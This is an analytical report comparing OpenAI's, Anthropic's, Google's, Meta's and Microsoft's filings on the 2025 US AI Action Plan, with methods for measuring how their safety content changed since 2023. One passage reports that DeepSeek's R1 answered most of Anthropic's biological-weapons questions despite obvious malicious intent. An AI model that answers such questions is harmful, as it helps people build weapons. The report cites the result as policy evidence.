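| Order | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption and a voluntary federal partnership (pp. 6–7) | Federal testing of powerful models (pp. 3–4) | Energy for data centres (p. 3) |
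| 2 | Export controls (pp. 7–10) | Export controls (pp. 4–5) | Export controls (pp. 3–4) |
| 3 | Copyright (pp. 10–11) | Security of frontier laboratories (pp. 5–6) | Research funding and national laboratories (pp. 4–5) |
| 4 | Infrastructure (pp. 11–13) | Energy (pp. 6–7) | Federal rules, including preemption and copyright (pp. 5–8) |
| 5 | Government adoption (pp. 14–15) | Government adoption (pp. 7–8) | Government adoption (pp. 8–9) |
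| 6 | | Monitoring AI's economic effects (pp. 8–9) | International standards, testing and liability (pp. 9–12) |

For the other companies' main requests, this section relies on press accounts. According to Platformer, Meta spent most of its filing arguing for open models. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* lists Meta's requests as no restrictions on open models, federal use of them, an executive order on fair use, and relief from conflicting state rules. For Microsoft, it lists power and computing, access to public data, trust and national security, and workforce skills. Amazon's list begins with energy, followed by international standards, training and government use of AI. PYMNTS may not have kept the order of the filings, so these lists are weaker evidence of priority than the table. Microsoft's list is consistent, though, with the May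 2025 testimony of its president, Brad Smith, who also emphasised public data and AI skills to the Senate Commerce Committee.

The companies differed in how much they relied on competition with China. OpenAI used it to justify its positions on all five of its main subjects. It argued, for example, that state AI laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones (p. 4). Anthropic cited China mainly in arguing for testing, export controls and laboratory security. Google named China only in a passage on patents (p. 6), although it wrote more generally about a "global AI competition" (p. 2). Google answered the same request without emphasizing China, so the government's framing alone does not explain OpenAI's emphasis.

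Three companies also cited the same Chinese model in support of different requests. DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled some American ones, in January 2025. OpenAI cited it to argue that American developers needed access to copyrighted material. Meta cited DeepSeek as a reason not to restrict open models. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious, and concluded that the government needed to be able to test such models quickly (p. 4). Platformer pointed out that OpenAI and Meta had wanted their policies before DeepSeek became famous, so those two companies were probably using it as a new argument for existing requests.

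### The positions side by side

The next table uses the same codes for five companies. "No request" means that the company's filing contains no request. "Not reported" means that the press accounts don't mention one, though the company may have made one.

| Code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Support, linked to a voluntary programme (pp. 6–7) | No request | Support for frontier models (p. 5) | Support | Not reported |
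| Export controls | Strict for China, looser for most others (pp. 7–10) | Stricter (pp. 4–5) | Lighter burden on US cloud companies (p. 4) | Oppose for open models | Not reported |
| Open models | Support both open and closed (pp. 7–8) | No general position | No request | Support, without restrictions | Not reported |
| Energy and infrastructure | Public finance and faster permits (pp. 12–13) | 50 more gigawatts by 2027 (p. 7) | Transmission and permitting reform (p. 3) | Not reported | Modern grid and permits for data centres |
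| Copyright | Preserve fair use (pp. 10–11) | No request | Fair use and text-mining exceptions (p. 5) | Executive order declaring training fair use | Not reported |
| Liability | Protection for companies that take part (pp. 6–7) | No request | No developer responsibility for customers' misuse (p. 11) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Government adoption | Faster security approval (p. 14) | AI for all suitable federal work (p. 7) | Compatible systems from several vendors (pp. 8–9) | Use open models | Use AI in defence |
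| Testing for national-security risks | Voluntary (p. 6) | Required if evidence shows critical risks (p. 3) | Voluntary, with results accepted abroad (p. 10) | Not reported | Not reported |

The firms agreed most on energy and government adoption. They disagreed most on export controls and on whether testing should ever be compulsory.

### Preemption and liability

OpenAI and Google both supported preemption, but they proposed different arrangements. Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would share knowledge and access with a federal office, and in return the government would give them relief from state AI bills, of which OpenAI counted 781 introduced that year (p. 6). Participating companies would receive "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models (pp. 6–7). OpenAI cited SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in September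 2024, as an example of such rules. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

The federal programme would be "purely voluntary and optional" (p. 6), and OpenAI did not propose a binding federal duty to replace the state rules that participants would escape. A coder who recorded only "preemption: support" would miss this detail, which matters more than the label because preemption can either replace state duties with federal ones or remove them without replacement.

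Google's request was shorter and did not require companies to join anything. Google asked for federal law to override state laws "that affect frontier AI models" and for a single national framework focused on national security (p. 5). It did not say what companies would have to do under that framework, and the evaluations it proposed elsewhere in the filing were voluntary.

Anthropic made no request on preemption, and coders should not read its later conditional opposition back into March 2025.

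According to Georgetown Law, Congress had removed a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a large budget bill before the administration published its plan in July 2025, and the plan turned to federal funding to influence the states. Georgetown Law describes the administration's earlier support for the moratorium as "seemingly in response" to OpenAI's proposal. But Google, Uber and JPMorgan Chase had also asked for preemption, so the evidence isn't enough to attribute that support to OpenAI in particular.

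Google's statement on liability attracted attention because it was so direct: "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users" (p. 11). The statement is narrower in context. Google was describing, in its section on international policy, how governments should divide responsibility if they impose legal obligations on high-risk systems. It also wrote that whoever has the most control over a step should be liable for that step, so a developer could still be liable for how it trained a model.

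Liability is hard to assign when a customer's misuse depends on a developer's failure. Suppose a company releases a model without testing it, and a customer uses it to help make a weapon. Under Google's principle of control, the company might be responsible for the missing test, but under Google's sentence on misuse, the company would not be responsible for the weapon. Google did not explain how a court should separate the two. OpenAI's proposal avoids the question by offering companies protection in return for participation, but it does not specify how much protection they would get.

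### Export controls and model weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all put export controls second, so they would look alike in a count of topics. OpenAI wrote the most about them, about three of its 15 pages. Anthropic wrote roughly half as much but asked for the strictest controls.

All three were responding to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a system that sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of chips and models. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Most other countries were in the second tier, which limited how many advanced chips they could buy. The third tier included China. The table shows what the companies wanted for each part of the system.

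| Target | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Keep strict controls and possibly extend them (pp. 9–10) | Add Nvidia's H20 chip (p. 5) | No specific request |
| Chips for most other countries | Loosen: move more countries into the top tier (pp. 7–8) | Tighten: review smaller orders and require agreements against smuggling (p. 5) | Loosen: reduce burdens on US cloud companies and speed up licences (p. 4) |
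| Model weights | Controls "if any" should also help US models spread (p. 9) | Restrict "certain model weights" (p. 4) | No request |
| Enforcement | Reward countries that manage smuggling risks (p. 9) | More money for the agency in charge (p. 5) | More resources and AI tools for the same agency (p. 4) |

OpenAI would have kept the three tiers but opened the top one to countries committed to "democratic AI principles". The second would hold only countries with a history of letting controlled technology reach China or its allies (pp. 7–9). Anthropic was more worried about countries where such diversion had not yet been detected. Under the rule, buyers in the second tier could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth some $40 million, without review. Anthropic wanted a lower limit but gave no number (p. 5).

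Anthropic's argument about the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China, was more technical. The H20 was weaker than the H100 for initial training, but Anthropic argued that it was very good at generating text, and that newer training methods depend on having a model generate many answers and learn from the best ones. OpenAI also suggested extending controls to chips used for large-scale text generation and such training (pp. 9–10). The two companies therefore agreed about chip controls on China, though they disagreed about much of the rest of the world.

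Business interests explain some of these positions. Google sells computing to customers abroad, so tighter limits would cost it money. Anthropic does not sell chips or run a cloud service, so tighter limits would cost it less, and they could hold back its Chinese competitors. But the rules Anthropic asked for would also burden Google, one of its main investors and suppliers. Google's half-page on the subject is not its full position, because it planned to file a separate analysis of the rule by 15 May.

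It is unclear whether Anthropic's and Meta's requests on model weights conflicted. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some weights but did not say which. Meta warned that export controls on open models would "take the U.S. out of that race" against China. The Diffusion Rule covered the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempted open ones. If Anthropic wanted only to enforce or tighten that system, the government could have met its request without restricting Meta's Llama models, but if it also wanted controls on open weights, the two requests were incompatible. Coding the firms' positions as "support" and "oppose" is accurate only if the codebook separates open from closed weights.

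OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice" and wrote that America needed both (pp. 7–8). It wanted open models to be available in friendly countries so that developers there would build on American technology. Meta made a similar geopolitical case for openness and devoted most of its filing to it, compared with two sentences in OpenAI's. Mistral, a French developer that releases weights, also supported open models. According to PYMNTS, it also argued for antitrust enforcement, so open developers can want more government intervention in some areas.

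In May 2025 the administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) reported. This removed the system that OpenAI had wanted to modify and Anthropic had wanted to tighten.

### Testing for national-security risks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed that the federal government should be able to evaluate frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Google wrote that these evaluations were "particularly valuable" where the government had unique expertise (p. 10). OpenAI wanted officials to give companies classified information about threats and to check foreign models for backdoors (p. 6).

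Of the three firms, only Anthropic contemplated a legal duty to test models. It asked the government to first build the staff, computing infrastructure and tests needed to assess them. The duty would follow only if the evidence then showed critical national security risks (p. 3), so Anthropic did not ask for it to begin in 2025. Under the codebook, the request counts as a binding duty, with the condition recorded beside it.

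Anthropic supported the request with evidence of risk from its own product. Company and government tests had found "concerning improvements" in the ability of its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to help with parts of biological weapons development (p. 3). Anthropic may benefit if rivals have to test their models, since it already tests its own. But it was also telling an administration hostile to new requirements that one might become necessary.

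Google wanted voluntary evaluations and an international norm of "home government" testing (p. 10). Under this norm, an American company would work with the US government on a narrow set of tests, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. This would reduce duplicated work and protect secrets. It would also make the quality of the American tests much more important, since foreign governments would rely on them. Coders should record two recommendations, one for testing by the home government and one against repeating it abroad.

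Misuse dominated all three filings. In a comment below a copy of Anthropic's summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader complained that the company had neglected accidents that involve no malicious user. The criticism is mostly fair. Anthropic's filing comes closest to addressing such accidents when it requests a study of the security needed to ensure "sufficient control" over highly agentic models (p. 6). The request is one of eight items listed in a section mainly about theft.

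Companies may also have left some of this subject to their association. The Frontier Model Forum, which works on severe national security and public safety risks, submitted its *FMF Response* (2025) on 14 March. The limit of one response per institution still allowed the Forum's members to be heard both individually and through the Forum.

After the plan came out in July, Anthropic praised its measures on testing and wrote that many of its recommendations "reflect" the company's filing. The recommendations may reflect that filing, but OpenAI and Google had also asked for federal evaluation of models. Anthropic still wanted stricter export controls and standards for transparency.

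### Shared topics and competing products

Every company with a reported position on energy wanted more of it, and faster permits were a common request, but the companies differed over scale and money. Anthropic proposed 50 additional gigawatts for the American AI industry by 2027. Google cited a projection that demand from AI data centres would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026 (p. 3). Anthropic's proposal for one country exceeded that projected worldwide increase, although the two figures cover different periods.

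OpenAI asked for the most public financial support, including a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans and guaranteed government purchases of computing power (p. 12). It explained that data centres are expensive for newcomers competing with established cloud companies. OpenAI was one of those newcomers, while Google and Amazon already owned large networks of data centres.

OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed on copyright but proposed different remedies. OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers could use copyrighted data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over" (p. 10). It wanted the government to defend fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, in litigation and international negotiations. Google made a calmer case, based on avoiding long negotiations with rights holders, and discussed copyright alongside privacy and patents (pp. 5–6). Meta wanted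 the President to settle the issue by executive order. According to Georgetown Law, the July plan did not address fair use.

Anthropic did not mention copyright, although a group of authors had sued it over training data in August 2024. The topic was on the government's list, and the company's filing was five pages under the limit. The omission was probably deliberate, but the filing does not explain it.

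Several companies supported government adoption of AI but described a market that suited their own products, so a code for "government adoption: support" would hide the competition between them. OpenAI wanted a faster route to security approval, with possible criteria that included US incorporation and having a model of the company's own in the top 20 on a recognised benchmark (p. 14). A company that only resells other companies' models would fail the benchmark test. Meta wanted agencies to use open models. Google wanted systems from several vendors that work together, and rules against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices" (p. 8). It named no company, but it had complained to the European Commission about Microsoft's cloud licensing in September 2024.

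As in the open-weights inquiry, commercial interests predict the details of a request better than the broad position.

### What the press summaries left out

The press accounts vary in how well they represent the filings. Meyer wrote the Fortune article without Meta's filing, so it could not include the company's case against export controls on open models. Meta gave Platformer a copy in the week after the deadline, so Platformer could include that argument.

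Just Security grouped responses by theme. Its introduction names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. Grouping by theme makes it easy to compare what companies wrote on one subject, but it hides the order of their requests and makes omissions hard to notice. For example, a reader can learn who supported preemption without noticing that OpenAI put it first and Anthropic left it out.

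Brief summaries tend to leave out conditions. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic wanted federal testing for cyber and biological risks, but omitted that it might want testing to become compulsory and that it wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute and restrict some model weights. PYMNTS also described 50 gigawatts as Anthropic's projection of what developers would need, when Anthropic had proposed it as a national target. It listed a wish to unify state laws as something the filings had in common, but this is not true of Anthropic's.

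Platformer quoted Google's sentence on misuse without the condition before it or the principle that liability should follow control. It also miscounted OpenAI's uses of the word "safety", reporting one instead of three. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that Google wanted "balanced export controls". The phrase is Google's own, but it is fairly uninformative without the complaint about cloud companies that follows it in the filing.

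Companies' summaries also need to be checked against their filings. Anthropic wrote on its website that it expected that powerful AI systems "will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027. In the filing, it wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (p. 2). A coder who used the web page would record a firmer forecast with an earlier end date. Google's blog post is closer to its filing, and both begin with investment and energy.

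OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each asked the Trump administration to keep something it had inherited from Biden, a similarity that PYMNTS and Platformer both missed. OpenAI wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule's three tiers. Anthropic recommended using Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its accompanying framework (p. 8). Google wanted to preserve existing limits and risk-management practices for AI in national security (p. 9). These requests conflicted with the administration's stated direction, unlike the companies' praise for American dominance.

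## Comparing companies with other respondents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all asked for more energy in 2025, but so did respondents that run no data centres. According to Just Security, these included the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. If nearly every respondent raises a topic, a company raising it too is weak evidence of its priorities. Researchers therefore need to compare how much attention a company gave a topic with how much other respondents to the same consultation gave it.

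### Choosing a baseline

IFP's database of Action Plan recommendations provides a baseline for comparing a company with all organisations. The table compares this baseline with an invented company's 20 recommendations. The ratio is the company's share divided by the share for all organisations.

| Topic | All organisations (of 4,784) | Invented company (of 20) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 (24%) | 5 (25%) | 1.1 |
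| Evidence of risks | 605 (13%) | 1 (5%) | 0.4 |
| Export controls | 194 (4%) | 2 (10%) | 2.5 |

The company made more recommendations on infrastructure than on export controls, but only its interest in export controls is unusual compared with other respondents. These ratios are unstable because they are based on few recommendations. With one fewer recommendation on export controls, the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.2.

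IFP compared frontier developers as a group with other organisations. The developers focused on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Think tanks focused on security and export controls. The finding on risk is surprising, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all supported federal testing of models. Testing may have been only a small share of their requests. A group average also doesn't show that Anthropic put testing first.

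A baseline also helps show whether a company's silence on a topic is unusual. "Data & IP" was among the three most popular topics for organisations, which makes Anthropic's silence on copyright more notable. Open source drew only 156 recommendations, so at least 565 of the 721 organisations made none about it, and it was normal that Google made no request on the topic.

The choice of respondents can change the result of a comparison. Individuals sent about 93% of the Action Plan responses, and IFP found that about 95% of theirs concerned copyright. Compared with all 10,068 responses, even OpenAI, which made copyright one of its five main subjects, would seem to neglect it. Individuals' share also varies between consultations. It was 74% in the 2024 inquiry on open weights and 36% of the published responses to an Australian consultation on responsible AI, according to *Lost in Translation*.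 It is usually better to compare a company with other organisations, divided by type.

Imbue, an AI company, analysed the responses to NTIA's 2023 consultation on AI accountability, and its findings provide a baseline for judging companies' positions. Companies and industry groups generally favoured self-regulation, and those open to government rules usually wanted them to be narrow. Nonprofits and academics pressed harder for enforceable legal standards. Compared with those responses, OpenAI's and Google's support for voluntary testing in 2025 was ordinary for companies, while Anthropic's conditional request for a legal duty was unusual. The comparison is only approximate because the baseline comes from a different consultation two years earlier.

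### What different groups wrote about

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used topic modelling and frequency analysis to compare Action Plan responses from individuals, academics, the private sector and others. They also compared these groups' topics with those of the final plan, and released software for cleaning the texts.

In topic modelling, software sorts texts into groups that use similar language, without a codebook written in advance. It lists the most characteristic words in each group, and a researcher decides what subject they represent. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of job advertisements, used BERTopic, a common tool that converts each text into numbers representing its meaning and groups texts with similar numbers. BERTopic produced 18 topics, although the researchers had not set a number beforehand. Frequency analysis,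 a simpler method, counts how often words or topics appear.

The text needs cleaning because the software can form groups around any repeated language. The study of job advertisements first removed company names and standard recruitment phrases. Consultation responses also contain standard phrases, such as the statement that a document is approved for public release, which could become a "topic" if left in. A developer that often mentions its own name or products might also end up in a group by itself.

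Karakanta and colleagues found that individuals expressed strong concerns about AI's effects on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. This difference predates 2025, as Imbue found that individuals who responded to NTIA in 2023 wrote much more about job loss and copyright than about discrimination or uncontrollable systems. Organisations also differed from each other. The study that sorted the Action Plan responses into six worldviews found that civil society was more concerned with risk and accountability than industry was.

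Karakanta and colleagues report that the final plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and that individuals' concerns were less prominent. But two texts can cover the same topic and take different positions on it. A topic model could easily group Anthropic's and Meta's requests on export controls together even though they conflict, and a government could write about all the topics an industry emphasises and still reject its requests.

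Topic modelling is therefore useful for discovering subjects in a large docket, but not for comparing what companies want. In a study of EU policy on AI, Golpayegani (2025) paired it with thematic analysis, in which people interpret the texts. A study of company filings needs a similar second step, with people coding the requests.

### Why resemblance does not prove influence

Even if the plan had adopted the private sector's positions as well as its topics, companies would not necessarily have been the cause. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with responses from 755 organisations. It found agreement on AI education, energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. But the plan left out three priorities that were common in the responses: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. The plan also gave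 high priority to opposing "woke AI", which few organisations had raised.

Nearly all of the individuals' responses concerned copyright, which the plan did not mention. That omission could explain much of the distance between the plan and their responses. It would produce a large gap in a topic model even if officials had treated individuals' other concerns the same way as companies' concerns.

The overlap between the plan and the companies' submissions has several possible explanations. The government's request listed energy, export controls and procurement, so the companies and the plan may both have followed that list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the list also included intellectual property. Companies also had good reason to request what officials already wanted, and some may have persuaded officials in private.

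Influence is easier to study when an agency publishes a draft, because researchers can see what changed. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided proposed rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into separate legal obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties. They then matched public comments to these obligations and checked which obligations the agency revised.

The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. The difference was smaller and statistically inconclusive when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, so the overall gap may not reflect commenters' influence. The EPA may instead revise some rules more heavily, and those rules may also attract more comments. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

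None of this shows that companies lack influence. Fan and Yao cite earlier research by Yackee and Yackee, which found that business commenters, but not others, affected the content of final rules. Influence on the Action Plan is harder to test because the government published no draft before asking for responses. The best available evidence would be a specific proposal that only one company made, that officials had not already suggested, and that later appeared in the plan. Google's proposal that other countries accept safety tests by a developer's home government is the kind of request to look for. Even if the plan included it, the idea could have come from a private meeting rather than the filing.

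### How much evidence respondents cite

Respondents can also differ in how much evidence they give officials. Tran and colleagues studied this to test a theory called information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying large amounts of complex technical information. If companies do this through consultations, one might expect their responses to contain more evidence than those of other respondents.

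The researchers kept 2,664 of the 13,698 responses from 40 US dockets. Their two-page minimum removed 10,452, of which individuals had written 8,327 and most of the others were form letters. The filter is reasonable for a study of citations, but it means the results for individuals describe only the few who wrote at length.

Tran and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To check it, they marked 4,813 citation passages by hand in 101 documents. Depending on the kind of passage, 80% to 82% of what Gemini extracted was correct, and it found 81% to 90% of the passages marked by hand. These figures count near matches as correct, but the paper's main text sets the threshold for a near match at 85% similarity, while its appendix sets it at 75% or 80%.

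They then estimated how many citations each type of respondent would include in a response of the same length, allowing for differences between organisations and dockets. The last column of the table shows each ratio multiplied by 4.01, the paper's estimate of the number of citations in a business response of typical length.

| Respondent | Citations relative to business | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations |
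|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | – | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |

Extraction errors are unlikely to explain the gap between businesses and universities, because Gemini would have had to miss more than half of the citations in business responses while finding nearly all of those in university responses. But the paper does not report accuracy by type of respondent, so smaller biases are possible.

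Adjusting for length makes a large difference, because a raw citation count would mostly measure length. In the model, doubling a response's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4. Meta's 2024 filing on open weights had about 12,500 words and OpenAI's about 2,200, so the model would predict about nine times as many citations from Meta even if the two companies had the same citation habits.

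Respondents also cited different kinds of sources. Websites made up 54% of the 26,540 citations that Tran and colleagues classified, and businesses relied on them heavily. In submissions of equal length, universities cited research articles at 7.84 times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the business rate, which the researchers interpret as a possible division of labour between companies and their associations. A study that looks only at developers' own filings could therefore miss much of the legal evidence submitted on their behalf.

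Some of these ratios differ slightly within the paper. The ratio for universities' research citations is 8.16 in one figure, but 7.84 is the better number because readers can recalculate it from the regression table. That table also lists 26 dockets, while the text refers to 40, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Citations to a respondent's own work

A company can also cite evidence it produced itself. Tran and colleagues counted a citation as a self-citation if it led to the respondent's own website or to a paper by someone affiliated with the respondent. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%). The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions, so most of the heaviest self-citers were not businesses.

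Businesses differed more from other respondents in the kind of their own research they cited. Of their 117 self-citations to research, 75 (64.1%) were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review. The share was 48.6% for civil society and 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues rightly present this result as exploratory, since a few companies with many preprints could account for most of the 75.

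Citing preprints is also normal in AI research, where papers often appear long before a journal or conference accepts them. Preprints made up 41.9% of all research citations in the study, and their share did not differ reliably between types of respondent. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later passed peer review.

In Tran and colleagues' table, 40.3% of universities' research citations were to their own work, compared with 15.6% for businesses. This contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that businesses "most often refer to their own research". Businesses were distinctive in relying on preprints when they did cite themselves.

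### Applying these results to frontier developers

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports results for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft, and the paper does not name the 38 heaviest self-citers. OpenAI and Google appear only in examples of how the method works. The "business" category covers every kind of company that filed. If the five developers had each filed in ten of the dockets, they would account for only 50 of the 709 business responses.

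Averages for businesses are a poor guide to any one company because respondents of the same type vary widely. Tran and colleagues estimate that the middle 95% of organisations cite themselves at 0.17 to 5.85 times the typical rate for their type. The same calculation for their model of citations by type of evidence gives a range of about one-fifteenth to 15 times the typical number. The gap between businesses and universities is small by comparison.

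Some respondents may also be in the wrong category. The researchers used a language model to assign each organisation an industry code, and 84% of the codes were correct in a test set of 100. They kept only the codes assigned with high confidence and merged them into broad types, which probably removed some of the errors.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. Their data show that businesses do not overwhelm agencies with citations. But a company can submit pages of complex technical argument without citing anything, and the study did not measure that.

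The researchers also describe businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow officials' options, and civil society organisations as "honest brokers", who broaden them. The number of citations is weak evidence for this, because a respondent can cite 20 sources that all support one policy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policy options respondents endorsed or examine how respondents used their sources.

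Citation counts can also miss evidence that only frontier developers hold. Anthropic's test results on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and biological weapons, for example, are useful to officials even without a footnote. A better measure would record each factual claim, whether the company supported it, and whether an outsider could check that support. It would count an unpublished company test as evidence, but as weaker evidence than a test that a government laboratory had repeated.

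## Measuring change in safety content since 2023

The best-known evidence that companies stopped writing about safety is a word count that Platformer published in March 2025. Platformer reported that "safety" appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's Action Plan filings and not at all in Meta's, and that Anthropic used it only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. It concluded that the companies had heeded Vice President Vance's warning against "hand-wringing about safety". OpenAI's filing actually uses the word three times, which is still very few for 15 pages.

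Platformer gave no figures for earlier filings, so its count cannot show a decline. Testing for a decline requires measuring filings from several years in the same way, using a better measure than the count of one word. Three US consultations make this comparison possible: NTIA's 2023 inquiry into AI accountability, its 2024 inquiry into open weights, and the 2025 Action Plan request.

### What a count of "safety" misses

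Anthropic's 2025 filing is the clearest case. It presented requests for federal testing and stronger laboratory security as matters of national security. Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter. But Anthropic had used some of this language before Trump returned to office. Its 2023 filing warned that frontier models could create risks "rising to the level of national security concerns".

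Stock phrases also inflate the count. Microsoft's 2024 filing on open weights used "safety" about 28 times, about 20 of them paired with "security", as in "AI safety and security". Dropping "safety" from those pairs would cut the count by more than half without changing what Microsoft requested.

Agency names have a similar effect. About 11 of the 40 uses in Meta's 2024 filing refer to the US AI Safety Institute or its foreign counterparts. The US institute did not exist when companies filed in June 2023, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A company's count could therefore rise and then fall only because the agency was created and later renamed.

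The word "safety" also covers more than severe harm. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) twice used "trust and safety", the industry's term for content moderation. Its examples of existing safety tests concerned erotic content, hateful content and self-harm.

### Measuring the three dockets

The comparison starts with NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), which asked how outsiders could get reliable evidence that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". It drew roughly 1,447 responses, according to NTIA (2023). OpenAI and Anthropic published their filings. The figures below for Google and Microsoft rely on a trade-press summary, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*, which describes the companies' main requests but does not allow a word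 count of their filings.

The table uses the following rules:

- The count covers "safety" but not "safe" or "safely", and excludes footnotes, web links, section headings and restated questions. The last exclusion matters for Meta, which reprinted at least five NTIA questions containing the word.
- Safety content has the same definition as in the comparison of the 2024 filings. The table gives its share of the main text, because paragraphs vary so much in length.
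- For 2025, the rates assume 400 to 500 words a page. The shares are upper limits based on the pages that contain each company's main sections on testing and security.

| Filing | Length | Uses of "safety" | Per 1,000 words | Share with safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2,200 words | 9 | 4.1 | 55% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 2,200 words | 4 | 1.8 | 65% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 15 pages | 3 | About 0.5 | At most 15% |
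| Anthropic, 2023 | 6,500 words | 35 | 5.4 | 75% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 10 pages | Institute's name only | Not counted | At most 30% |
| Google, 2023 | Summary only | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Google, 2024 | 8,000 words | 36 | 4.5 | 55% |
| Google, 2025 | 12 pages | 1 | About 0.2 | At most 25% |
| Meta, 2024 | 12,500 words | 40 | 3.2 | 30% |
| Meta, 2025 | Press accounts only | 0 | 0 | Not counted |
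| Microsoft, 2023 | Summary only | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 4,700 words | 28 | 6.0 | 40% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Press accounts only | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

One person made these counts by hand, and the larger totals could be off by one or two. The shares are less certain, as in the 2024 comparison. The word count for Anthropic's PDF is an estimate because text-extraction software runs many of its words together, so a simple count would be too low and make the rate look too high.

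OpenAI is the only company with figures for all three years. Between 2023 and 2024, its use of the word "safety" fell by more than half, while its safety content rose from about 55% to 65% of the text. The share rose more sharply, from about 20% to 55%, under a stricter rule that counts only severe risks and leaves out content moderation and routine testing. In 2024, OpenAI wrote mostly about "catastrophic risks", "assessments" and "mitigations", so counting the word "safety" would wrongly suggest that the subject took up less of the filing.

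Both measures fell in 2025. OpenAI's rate dropped to roughly a quarter of its 2024 level and Google's to less than a twentieth. Safety content also took up a much smaller share of their filings, even at the upper limits in the table. Platformer was right that the 2025 filings contained little about safety, though the word count overstates the change for Anthropic.

Averaging the companies in each docket would also distort the trend. The average rate fell from 4.8 in 2023 to 3.9 in 2024, but the 2023 figure covers OpenAI and Anthropic, and the 2024 figure covers OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic has no known filing in the 2024 docket, so part of the apparent fall comes from the change of companies. Trends should be calculated separately for each company.

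### Requests for binding duties

The amount of safety content does not show what a company wanted the government to do about safety. The next table counts the separate duties that each company wanted the government to impose on developers, or on the firms that supply their computing power, to prevent severe harm. Where a company wrote only that something "could" or "should" happen, the table gives a range, and only the higher number includes these ambiguous requests.

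| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 to 5: registration and licensing; possibly risk assessments, safeguards and licences for computing providers | 0 to 2: possibly testing and safeguards | 0 |
| Anthropic | 6: see below | No known filing | 1, conditional: testing |
| Google | None reported | 0 to 3: possibly testing, cybersecurity and a trial period before open release | 0 |
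| Meta | Unknown | 0 | None reported |
| Microsoft | At least 1: licensing | 0 to 2: possibly licensing and export restrictions | None reported |

OpenAI changed its requests the most. In June 2023, it supported registration and licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models. A developer might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licence holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security measures. OpenAI compared this with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It also suggested requiring licences for companies that supply computing power, to help the government enforce the rules.

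Nine months later, OpenAI still wanted developers of the most expensive models to assess catastrophic risks before release, but it no longer mentioned licences. It "strongly" supported the US AI Safety Institute's voluntary approach. By March 2025 it was proposing a voluntary federal partnership that would give participants relief from state laws. OpenAI supported testing throughout but stopped asking for it to be required by law.

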